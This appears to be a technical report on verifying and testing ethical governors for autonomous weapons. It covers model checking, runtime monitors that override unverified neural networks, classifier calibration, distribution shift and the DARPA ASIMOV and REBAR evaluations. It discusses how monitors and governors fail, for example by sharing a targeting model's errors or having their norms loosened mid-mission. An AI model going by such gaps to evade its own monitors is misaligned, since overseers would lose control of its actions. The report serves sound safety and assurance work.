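Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a governor obeys its own rules. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and writes down a property that should hold. Software then checks every state the system can reach and, if one breaks the property, reports the steps that led there.

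Suppose a toy governor has three variables, each true or false. F is true when any prohibition is true, M when the governor has given permission, and R when it sends the release command. The engineer wants no release command while any prohibition is true:

□ ¬(R ∧ F)

The symbol □ means "always", so □P is true if P holds now and in every future state (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*).

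The toy governor gives permission if F is false, and in a separate step releases the weapon if it has permission. This looks right, but a model checker would report a failure:

1. No prohibition applies, so the governor gives permission.
2. A bus drives into the target area, and F becomes true.
3. The governor still has permission, so it releases the weapon.

A tester would see this flaw only if a bus happened to arrive between the two steps. The engineer could fix it by making the governor check and release in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The checker would then find no reachable state that breaks the property.

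A governor that never releases anything also has this property, so the engineer needs a second one, such as that a release eventually follows if all the governor's tests stay satisfied. A governor with both properties could still kill the people on the bus, because a bomb may fall for 30 seconds and neither property covers a bus that arrives after the release. Wayne warns that nobody can verify a property without first stating it, and that TLA+, the language in question, cannot express some properties.

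The number of states also grows quickly. A position recorded to the nearest metre in a square 10 kilometres wide has 100 million possible values. Engineers often replace the position with a variable that has two values, "inside the area" and "outside", but then the proof doesn't cover the software that converts a position into one of them.

### A robot, two people and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a consequence engine, which is related to Arkin's governor. The engine simulates every action open to a robot, scores the predicted outcomes, and keeps the least harmful actions.

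Winfield and other colleagues had already built a governor for e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck headed for a goal while avoiding a hole, and others played people walking towards the hole. They suggested scoring a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10, so the robot should risk bumping into a person to prevent a fall. When one person was in danger, the robot diverted that person every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

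Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker that follows every possible execution of the program itself, to get proofs as well as test results. AJPF needs the program to be in Java, so they rewrote the engine from Python into Java. It also needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

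AJPF verified that the robot always reached its goal. It could not verify that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did verify the weaker property that a person does not fall if the robot believes that they are in danger and that it has a safe path to them. A second checker, PRISM, which calculates probabilities, found that the first person never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move was always to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person.

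The robot therefore obeyed the modest rule in every case but still failed to save the second person almost three-quarters of the time. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it did not make the robot stay where it could reach both people. A governor that checks one attack at a time could have the same problem if the targeting software flew the weapon into a position that left only bad options.

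The published formula for the modest property also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. By the usual conventions, □(danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen means that if the person is always in danger and always reachable, they never fall. The formula is therefore true of any run in which the person starts out safe, whatever happens later. The accompanying text makes clear that the intended meaning is "always, if the person is in danger and reachable, they never fall", which would be written □(danger ∧ path → □¬fallen). This may only be a slip in the printed paper, but a model checker given the printed formula would check it as written.

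The researchers then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. AJPF explored all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations and proved that the engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if every other action does too. This result is more useful to a weapons reviewer than the grid results because it does not depend on anyone's position.

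The proof still has gaps. In the check, no action could involve more than one fall or collision by a person. If the engine used the suggested scores and added them up over several people, three collisions would count 12 and one fall 10, so it would let someone fall to prevent three collisions. The proof would not have revealed this. The program that AJPF checked also differed from the one that drove the e-pucks, which used a weighted sum that included the distance to the goal. A reviewer should ask for a proof about the program installed in the weapon. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) says that if engineers write the robot's decision-making program in a language AJPF supports, they can check the code that will run, and do so beforehand, without slowing the robot down.

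### Proving the right thing

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, sort the properties their groups have proved since then into two kinds. One kind is about whether the program correctly implements the ethical theory its designers chose. For example, they gave a governor based on Asimov's three laws of robotics two or three possible tasks and checked every way of ranking them under each law. Whenever the governor chose a task that violated the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, all the alternatives violated the first or second.

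The other kind uses scenarios to check whether the designers chose the right rules. In one, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing and may have up to four sites available, including an empty field, an empty public road and a field with people in it. The model checker checked the combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

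A smart home shows why the scenarios are necessary. Its software followed the principle of double effect, the Catholic doctrine behind the "double intention" in Arkin's governor. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The software therefore treated the electricity use as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

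The software applied the doctrine as its designers had written it, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the rules without noticing the problem. The team that built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution. A model checker can find such a case if someone uses it to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night. For a weapon, lawyers could write similar requirements, such as that the governor never permits an attack whose blast reaches a listed hospital, whatever the target's military necessity.

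### A monitor that takes over

A proof about a governor does not cover the neural network that proposes the attacks. Runtime assurance lets engineers leave such complex software unverified by putting a simple, verified monitor between it and the machine. The monitor overrides the software when a safety condition is about to fail. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways to intervene. A "Simplex" design switches to a backup controller, while other designs change the original command gradually, subject to the safety limits.

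The tutorial's main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this escape path with a terrain map. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground. Just before the path would no longer clear it, the system flies the escape itself and then returns control to the pilot. US F-16s have carried Auto GCAS since 2014, and it has saved pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns. The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

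An ethical governor is structured much like Auto GCAS, but Auto GCAS depends on conditions that a weapon may not meet. The monitor has to be simple enough to verify, the machine needs a fallback known to be safe, and there must be enough time to use it.

Auto GCAS can use a simple monitor because the danger is easy to describe. Hills do not move or hide, and the aircraft's path follows from physics. A governor that enforces an area, a time limit or a list of protected sites can be similarly simple. A governor that has to recognize civilians needs a classifier, which makes it as hard to verify as the software it is supposed to check. If it uses the targeting model's own classifier, it will also make the same mistakes.

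A monitor needs enough time to intervene. Suppose a drone dives at 50 metres per second and its monitor takes half a second to react. The drone covers 25 metres in that time. If it then needs another 80 metres to turn away, the monitor has to recognize a protected object from at least 105 metres. If the camera can only make out a red crescent from 90 metres, even a perfect monitor will react too late. A gun that fires unguided shells allows no correction after the shot, so its governor has to finish all its checks before the gun fires.

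### Is holding fire always safe?

Arkin's governor treats holding fire as always permissible. This is nearly right under targeting law, which forbids many attacks and rarely requires one. But holding fire can endanger people, for example when a gun defends a ship's crew against missiles. If such a gun protects a refugee camp from armed drones, holding fire may lead to the deaths of the people the rules are meant to protect.

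The smart home had the same problem. Its rules forbade the evacuation, so the people inside would have stayed in a burning house.

The consequence engine treats doing nothing differently. It compares the available actions and keeps those with the lowest score, so it always keeps at least one. If holding fire were missing from the list, the engine would select the least harmful attack, even if every attack on the list was unlawful. A weapon designer would have to include holding fire every time. For the ship's gun, the designer would also have to score the crew's deaths if the gun doesn't fire, and the machine would weigh the crew's lives against the lives of anyone the shells might hit. A navy can avoid most of this by deciding beforehand, as with the Phalanx, that the gun may engage only objects approaching at a certain speed and on a certain course, and by keeping it away from civilian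 traffic.

Even when holding fire is the right choice, a drone has to come down somewhere, as an aborted missile does. The engineer should prove that the drone can reach a safe place from every point at which the governor may intervene. Once the drone is diving into a dense city, there may be no such place. In that case, the governor can intervene safely only before the dive.

### The falling cost of proof

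Until recently, armies could object that proving software correct cost too much. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls what a computer's other software may do. Its 2009 verification took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research tools, and estimates that a repeat would take less than 10.

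In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work started from existing tests, which feed a program many different inputs to see whether it crashes, and that it also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude proved that the code would not crash on any input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

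A separate project, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, suggests how much time AI could save on proofs. AI models translated 1,276 textbook statements into another proof language and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on the six hardest statements, whereas Theorem estimated that they would have needed 2.75 years to do the whole job themselves. This ratio may not hold for weapon software, which is less tidy than textbook statements.

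Engineers do not have to trust a language model that writes a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

A governor that never crashes can still approve an attack on a hospital. If a programmer accidentally wrote "or" for "and" in a prohibition, the program would run without crashing but give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) observes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An army would therefore need proof that the governor's decisions follow its rules, as well as proof that it does not crash. The part that evaluates the rules can be much smaller than a kernel, and a formula of a few lines can specify its correct behaviour, so cost is no longer a good reason to field it without a proof.

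### Judging a whole mission

The robot in the grid went wrong because its engine evaluated one action at a time. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that evaluates a system's whole course of behaviour, which they call its trajectory. They designed it for groups of AI systems in general rather than for weapons.

Each norm gets a function that is negative when the system violates it, and the more serious the violation, the lower the value. The filter multiplies the size of each violation by a weight and adds the results to get a penalty, Ψ (the Greek letter psi). If the controller proposes an action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimizes

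(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps the correction small, and η (eta) sets how strongly the filter enforces the norms. A longer version adds up expected rewards and penalties over several future steps. With a good enough model of the two people's movements, this version might have kept the robot out of the far corner. The filter also keeps a running total of penalties, called "mechanical guilt", which people can inspect. Arkin's "guilt" also grows with the harm done, but it switches weapons off.

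Batzorig and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated agents crossing a shared space. Without the filter, the agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. When each agent followed only norms about its own behaviour, this fell only to 17.9%. Norms about pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, and a further norm for the whole group reduced it to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This is decent evidence that separate rules for each drone in a group can miss dangers that arise between them. Batzorig and colleagues did not compare the filter with an ethical governor, and they describe their evaluation as illustrative.

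The filter would be dangerous as a replacement for a governor's prohibitions, because it only penalizes violations. Let u be 1 for firing and 0 for holding fire, and suppose the targeting software proposes to fire. The penalty is ηΨ for firing and (0 − 1)² = 1 for holding fire. The weapon fires whenever ηΨ is less than 1, so with η = 2 it would carry out an attack with a violation of Ψ = 0.4. Small corrections make sense for a robot's steering, but not for a decision with only two options, firing or holding fire.

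The running total also misses some harm that builds up over a mission. In the earlier example of ten attacks that each kill three civilians, every attack might stay below the limit, so each penalty would be zero and the "guilt" after thirty deaths would also be zero. Somebody would have to add a norm limiting total deaths. An ordinary governor could enforce that norm by counting estimated deaths and prohibiting any attack that would take the count past, say, 20, and a model checker could prove that it never permits such an attack.

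### What a proof leaves open

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Specification mistakes are common even in small exercises. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a collection of 161 programming problems with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them, although its creators had accepted every one. The law of armed conflict is far harder to specify than a programming exercise. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". If a supplier makes that claim, a reviewer should ask for the exact theorem and its assumptions.

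Those assumptions usually include the sensor inputs. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends verifying a robot's high-level decisions but notes that such checks assume its sensors are correct. The proofs about the robot in the grid concern what the robot believes about the people and the hole. If its camera missed a person, the robot would not believe that person was in danger, and the property would hold even as that person fell into the hole. Testing is needed to determine how often a weapon's sensors and classifiers make such mistakes.

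A proof also assumes that the hardware and supporting software work as described. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the developer kirancodes ran a verified data-compression program on many unusual inputs and found a memory error in the software underneath it, which the proof did not cover. In a weapon, heat, vibration and enemy jamming might also make a processor or data link behave in ways the mathematical model leaves out. Testers therefore still need to try the proved governor on the real computer.

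Other software on the same computer could also interfere with the governor, and a verified kernel helps prevent this. The proofs for the seL4 kernel include a property called integrity, which means that a program cannot change another program's data without permission. In a DARPA-funded project, Boeing engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and hired attackers who controlled its camera software could not reach the flight controls. An army could separate the governor from the targeting software in the same way.

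None of this protects the governor from people who have permission to change it. The consequence engine keeps the actions with the lowest harm score, so reversing one comparison sign would make it keep the most harmful ones. In the mechanical conscience, a norm with a weight of zero adds nothing to the penalty, however badly the system violates it. The paper's proof that a zero penalty means full compliance assumes every weight is above zero, but its definition of the weights allows zero. Batzorig and colleagues see the ability of operators to change the norms while the system is running as an advantage. For a weapon this is a risk, because the people under most pressure to attack could loosen the rules during the mission.

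Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, note that designers can verify a system with symbolic rules in advance because they choose its ethical theory before deployment and keep it fixed. Rules of engagement change between missions, however, so some proofs have to be repeated. A proof that the governor never releases a weapon while an active prohibition applies can hold for any set of rules, but it does not cover a prohibition that someone has deleted. Whether the governor meets the demand about listed hospitals depends on the rules loaded, and an army could have a computer check this again whenever the rules change. The weapon should not arm if that check fails, or if the rules lack the digital signatures of two authorized people, at least one from outside the unit that will use the weapon.

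## Measuring the reliability of perception and of the whole weapon

A governor can follow all its rules and still permit an unlawful attack if its evidence is wrong. Suppose the launcher drone's classifier labels a builder's truck carrying drainpipes as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.97. If the truck is inside the permitted area and no prohibition applies, the governor permits the strike, and any formal proof that it follows its rules still holds.

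Arkin and his co-authors based their 2009 design on what they called a major assumption, namely that even in the fog of war a weapon can identify its targets accurately and estimate how uncertain each identification is. A classifier can be fairly accurate and still estimate that uncertainty badly.

### What a confidence score means

Raising the threshold that a classifier's score has to pass reduces false alarms but makes the weapon miss more real targets. An army hunting launchers near a town could accept many misses, while a ship's crew under missile attack could not.

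The score looks like a probability, but training does not guarantee that it behaves like one. Engineers call a classifier calibrated if, among the objects to which it gives a score of 0.9, the label is right 90% of the time. To check this, testers sort the test objects into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels. In a hypothetical test, 200 objects score about 0.9 as launchers, but only 150 of them are launchers. The software is right 75% of the time at that score, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps over all the groups:

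ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of objects in group b, N is the total number of objects, a_b is the group's share of correct labels and c_b is its average score. A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If half the trucks in a test are launchers, software that gives every truck a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell launchers from other trucks.

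Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores, but the correction may not hold elsewhere. In a second hypothetical case, half the trucks in the test are launchers, and a score of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten. Launchers therefore get this score nine times as often as other trucks do. The army then sends the drone, unchanged, to a district where only one truck in 20 is a launcher, so there are 19 other trucks for each launcher. If the trucks look the same as before, a score of 0.9 is now right in 9 / (9 + 19) of cases, or about 32%.

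An army also cannot rely on the scores to show when they have become unreliable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one family of methods for estimating a radar detector's performance from its own outputs tends to overestimate that performance when conditions change. The paper proposes a correction that uses the mix of labels in the training data, but independently checking some of the objects would provide stronger evidence.

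### When lawful targets are rare

When lawful targets are rare, a large share of the objects a weapon flags can be civilian even if its overall error rate is low. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets and 950 are civilian. It detects 95% of the lawful targets and raises a false alarm for 2% of the civilian objects. On average, it flags 47.5 lawful targets and 19 civilian objects. About 29% of the flagged objects are therefore civilian, although the software has labelled almost 98% of the 1,000 objects correctly.

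The civilian share depends heavily on where the drone searches:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Lawful targets flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Civilian share of flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 81% |

With 50 lawful targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05% for only one in a hundred flagged objects to be civilian. A reviewer therefore needs separate detection and false-alarm rates instead of a single accuracy figure, along with an estimate of how common lawful targets are in the area.

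A governor would block some of the 19 civilian objects, such as those near a listed hospital or outside the permitted area. It would not block the rest, because they would reach it labelled as lawful targets.

### When the governor shares the mistake

Engineers often add a second check, hoping it will catch most of the first system's errors. Suppose a weapon's control software proposes an unlawful attack in 2% of cases, and the governor misses 5% of these errors. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an unlawful attack gets through is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

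Now suppose that 60% of the control software's errors come from a misperception that the governor shares, such as mistaking drainpipes for launch tubes. The governor cannot catch any of these. It still catches 95% of the other errors, so the chance of an unlawful attack is:

0.02 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.0124, or 1.24%

This is more than 12 times the first figure. A better governor would hardly help, since even one that caught every error that isn't shared would only reduce the rate to 1.2%. The weapon needs different evidence, such as a second sensor. If that sensor cut the shared errors from 60% to 10%, the rate would fall to 0.29%. But it has to fail in different circumstances from the first, and two cameras looking through the same smoke will probably fail together.

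A tester can easily miss errors that the governor shares with the rest of the weapon. If the tester gives the governor unlawful proposals along with correct evidence, the governor will catch 95% of the proposals, and the weapon will appear to fail less often than it does. The test also has to include the mistakes that the weapon's own sensors make.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that its drone attacks a wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to make this chance 5% or less when p is 0.001:

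n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

In this hypothetical case, the army therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials required is roughly three divided by the failure rate limit, so a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. If one failure occurs in the first test, the army would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

The test is also hard to pass. Even a drone ten times more reliable than required, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Testers could run cheaper trials with inert warheads, but each trial still has to resemble the intended use and add new information. Photographing the same truck in the same car park 3,000 times would not meet that requirement.

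Public demonstrations fall far short of this. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it successfully. By the same formula, one success alone rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Target recognition outside the test conditions

The calculation for 3,000 trials assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use. Engineers call a change in that mix distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates several kinds, which mathematicians describe with probabilities of the input x (here, a picture) and the label y:

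- In a covariate shift, the pictures change, so p(x) is different. Snow covers the trucks, for example.
- In a label shift, p(y) changes but each kind of object looks the same as before. The move to a district with fewer launchers was a label shift.
- In a concept shift, the right label for the same picture changes, so p(y|x) is different. The bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon is an example, if the label is "lawful target".

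More varied training pictures can help with snow. They cannot help with the bus if it looks the same on both trips.

An experiment with synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground in any weather, suggests how much a new setting can affect recognition. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicle types that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Images of the same vehicle type share features of the surrounding ground, and the network had learned them.

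Shaya next used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. The network trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then had to identify vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Random guessing would be correct about 2.5% of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
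| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the area around the vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better when it could not see the wider background, so the background was misleading it, but even then its accuracy was only 30.8%. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% on whole images from the new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, had already reported a sharp drop in performance and found no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

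Accuracy also fell as the gap between the training and test viewing angles grew. With the amount of training data fixed, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training angles helped only if one of them was closer to the test angle. For vehicle types whose nearest training images were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network identified 22.4% of vehicles when no type had images at the test angle, but only 9.0% when most other types did. In the second case, it assigned most of these vehicles to types it had seen at that angle. This is worrying for a weapon whose developers have collected many pictures of enemy vehicles and few of local civilian ones.

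These figures do not measure how often a weapon would attack unlawfully, because confusing two models of car counts as an error in this experiment but would not make a civilian car look like a military target. The accuracy in the training scenes is also probably inflated, because the set contains many nearly identical views of the same vehicle. Still, the drop is far too large to dismiss. A reviewer could ask any supplier of a targeting model to repeat the test with the vehicles blanked out, which takes little work. A high score would be a clear warning that the model relies on the background.

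There is less evidence from real battlefields. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier labelled 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, with accuracy depending on video quality. The researchers, from the Dutch organization TNO, had not trained it for this task, so a specialized military model might do much better. The variation between videos is more informative than the overall accuracy, because an average would have hidden the poor result on the second video.

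An opponent can also cause the shift deliberately, so a test result may no longer hold once the enemy changes how its vehicles look. Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on military vehicles to confuse Ukrainian software. In the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explains that the striped vehicles no longer resemble the training images, but that developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of them.

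CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports more favourable results. The range at which Ukrainian drones can recognize a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in optimal conditions. The software can also counter some decoys and camouflage that deceive people. A reviewer who used the two-kilometre range to calculate how long the governor has to intervene would get twice the time available at the average combat range.

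Armies can also try to detect a shift while the weapon is in use, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests for drones. A governor could then block attacks whenever the detector finds that the surroundings are unfamiliar. This should help with snow and striped paint, but not with the bus, which looks familiar. The detector would also need its own tests to show how often it misses a shift.

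### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

A drone may accurately recognize both a launcher and the children beside it and still attack, so accuracy does not cover everything a weapon has to get right. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it.

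DARPA (2024) gave contracts to seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, to develop tests rather than weapons or the algorithms that control them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." *ASIMOV*, DARPA's description of the programme, defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. A high score might therefore partly reflect obedience, so a legal reviewer would need to see the results for civilian protection separately.

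Arkin has returned to the subject with colleagues from Penn State and Lockheed Martin. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose "Autonomous Readiness Levels" that depend on three components:

- Ethical difficulty describes how demanding the mission is.
- Ethical capability describes what the weapon should be able to do, judging by its specifications, design and test records.
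- Ethical activity describes how the weapon behaves in many simulated versions of the mission.

Evaluators score difficulty and capability before the simulation starts, while activity depends on the run. The paper takes its example mission, a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, from the work of Arkin's group on the ethical governor.

An assurance case connects these scores to evidence. It is a structured argument that begins with a broad claim, here that the weapon acts ethically. Evaluators divide this into claims that the weapon is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which are the US Department of Defense's principles for AI. They keep dividing these claims until test observations can support each one directly. For example, a claim about distinction might rest on how often the drone recognized an ambulance in the simulator.

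For each of the five principles, the weapon gets a number and, where appropriate, letters. Under responsibility, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers show percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters mark abilities that the law doesn't require, such as A for double intention.

The proposal is useful because it ties a level to a particular mission. A drone could be at level 2 over the desert and level 0 over a town. But Arkin and colleagues do not give the function that combines the three components, their graph of claims is still under development, and they report no test results. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement on the legal minimum would mean for proportionality, which has no agreed unit.

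### The results so far

The most informative published results are in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Kitware. *REBAR* acknowledges DARPA funding but does not name ASIMOV, though its aims and its idea of readiness levels are much the same as ASIMOV's. The team tested software for a simulated drone that searches for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. The 215 configurations varied the direction of approach, the target's concealment, and the number and proximity of civilians.

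The drone distinguished military from civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. However, it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in configurations with a low difficulty rating. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. In these tests, the drone's perception was adequate, but it used the information poorly. A governor could therefore prevent this kind of failure with a simple rule against marking anything near a detected bystander.

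Each test condition, such as rain, fog or altitude, has a difficulty rating from 10 to 100, and the whole test gets the rating of its easiest condition. If the drone recognizes a truck in thick fog but without rain, the test counts as easy because there was no rain. This is a cautious way to credit successes, but a failure in an "easy" test may have happened under conditions that were hard in some other respect, which slightly weakens the finding about low difficulty ratings.

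A drone's score can also rise when it fails an observation. In the researchers' example, one attribute depends on three observations with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If the drone passes all three, its score is 30, the lowest difficulty it passed, and its success rate is 100%. If it fails the observation rated 30 and passes the other two, its score rises to 50, while its success rate falls to about 67%. The researchers report both numbers because of this effect; an official who quoted only the score could easily prefer the worse drone.

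Combining several ethical measures into one score creates another problem. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes weighting each measure by how much it varies across simulated situations. The study comes from the University of New South Wales, although it may not be part of the DARPA programme. Under this method, casualties would count for less if they were high in every scenario, because they would vary little. That may help a computer choose between similar plans, but it is a poor way to judge a weapon, because uniformly high casualties are a reason to reject all the plans. Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a commander and assume that somebody has already found acceptable measures of harm, which is most of the difficulty in assessing proportionality.

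### What simulation leaves out

Simulation makes 3,000 trials affordable, and it lets testers simulate children beside a launcher without endangering anyone. It can also separate causes of failure. REBAR's testers can replace the drone's camera software with the simulator's record of where everything is. If a mission fails with the camera software but succeeds with the simulator's record, perception caused the failure. This comparison would help an army find out how many errors a governor and the targeting software share.

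But the 95% confidence from 3,000 simulated trials applies only to the simulated world. If its designers included no trucks carrying drainpipes, another million runs would not reveal that mistake. The simulated objects may also be too clean, or the simulated fog may affect pixels differently from real fog. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the move from simulation to hardware as an open problem even for a robot that grasps space debris and has no enemy trying to deceive it. Diller and colleagues say their simulation cannot measure the reliability of a physical kill switch or resistance to physical tampering.

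Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because companies have driven them long distances on real roads. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that real-world tests were essential for finding hidden failures in the cars, and that testing AI weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. Armies cannot ethically learn from battlefield errors as a car company learns from a minor collision, but they can build realistic test ranges with civilian vehicles, smoke and jamming, and ask an independent team to play the enemy.

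Tests that examine only behaviour may also fail to show why a system acted as it did. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes software that changes the order of its targets. The software may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander, and the new list can be identical in both cases. A drone that attacks the right truck because of the ground beneath it would also pass such a test. Testers can catch some of these accidental successes by moving the truck to different ground, and an explanation of the model may help them decide what else to change.

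*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by American scholars on how states should develop such weapons, calls for testing throughout a weapon's life, with some tests repeated whenever an army moves it to a new environment. For high-risk uses, it recommends data from real conditions over simulated data. It also supports gradual deployment, in which an army first permits only the functions it has tested well. The launcher drone might begin by reporting launchers to an operator and later attack them only in empty desert. The reports would provide thousands of realistic trials in which a mistake need not kill anyone, as long as the operator checked each report properly.

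The article also describes a US proposal for four types of test: of the algorithm, of people working with the machine, of the integrated system, and of real users in realistic operations. A reviewer needs all four because a good component can fail inside a weapon. Suppose a drone's navigation works in 95% of missions, its target recognition in 90% and its fuse in 95%. If the failures are independent, the whole drone succeeds in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of missions. That figure does not distinguish a drone that crashes in an empty field from one that hits a bus, so testers should count harmless and dangerous failures separately.

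### Reliability depends on the user

These results make it doubtful that a weapon has a single reliability figure. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that it does not, and that the people who use and maintain a weapon affect its reliability as much as the surroundings do. It gives the example of a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory. A trained marine who keeps the sand out may still get better results in the desert than an untrained person in the laboratory. The essay therefore recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it.

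Its second example, the anti-radiation missile, is closer to an autonomous weapon. These missiles home in on radio sources and, like the Harpy, generally cannot tell military sources from civilian ones. If a commander fires one into an area that contains both, it may hit a civilian transmitter. According to the essay, the missile has still behaved predictably, and the commander was negligent to use it there.

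This is a good objection to general statements such as "autonomous weapons are unreliable", and to manufacturers' general claims that their weapons are reliable. Testers can still publish useful figures by giving a false-alarm rate for each setting and each level of operator training. The argument applies less well to weapons that select their own targets. A marine can clear a jam during a fight, but the operator of a drone without a radio link cannot correct a wrong label after launch. The operator has to apply skill earlier, when choosing the area, time and target type.

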